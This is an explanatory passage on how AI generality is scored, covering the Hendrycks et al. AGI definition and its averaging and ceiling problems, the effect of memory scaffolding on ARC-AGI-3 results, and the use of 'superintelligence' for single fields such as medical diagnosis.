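A single score for breadth has to combine abilities that may be at very different levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

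GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that the total can mislead, since an AI with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. An ordinary average gives that AI the same score as one with 90% in every ability. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give the first AI zero and the second 90%.

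The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so later gains on FrontierMath could not raise its successors' scores on the scale. An upload of such an adult would score 100% whether it ran at normal speed or a thousand times that speed. The scale can therefore help identify when AI has the full human range of cognitive abilities, but not whether it is weakly or strongly superhuman. It does not measure physical skill.

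An AI's abilities also depend on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Better software, such as software that gives the AI a better memory, may therefore close a gap in its abilities without any change to the model.

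### "Superintelligence" in a single field

Some companies have dropped breadth from the definition of superintelligence. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) presented the first version of Microsoft's diagnostic system, and the company announced the *Science* study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result an important step towards medical superintelligence, without claiming that Microsoft had reached it.

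While AI is so uneven across fields, it is more precise to name the field, as in "superhuman at diagnosis", than to give the whole system a single level. The Levels of AGI scale already has a category for this, superhuman narrow AI.

But calling a system a superintelligence because it surpasses people in one field changes what the word implies. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that surpasses people at designing machines. A diagnostic system can be better than every doctor without being able to improve itself. If "superintelligence" covers both, someone who reads that a company plans to build one by 2030 can't tell whether to expect a better medical tool or the end point of a takeoff.
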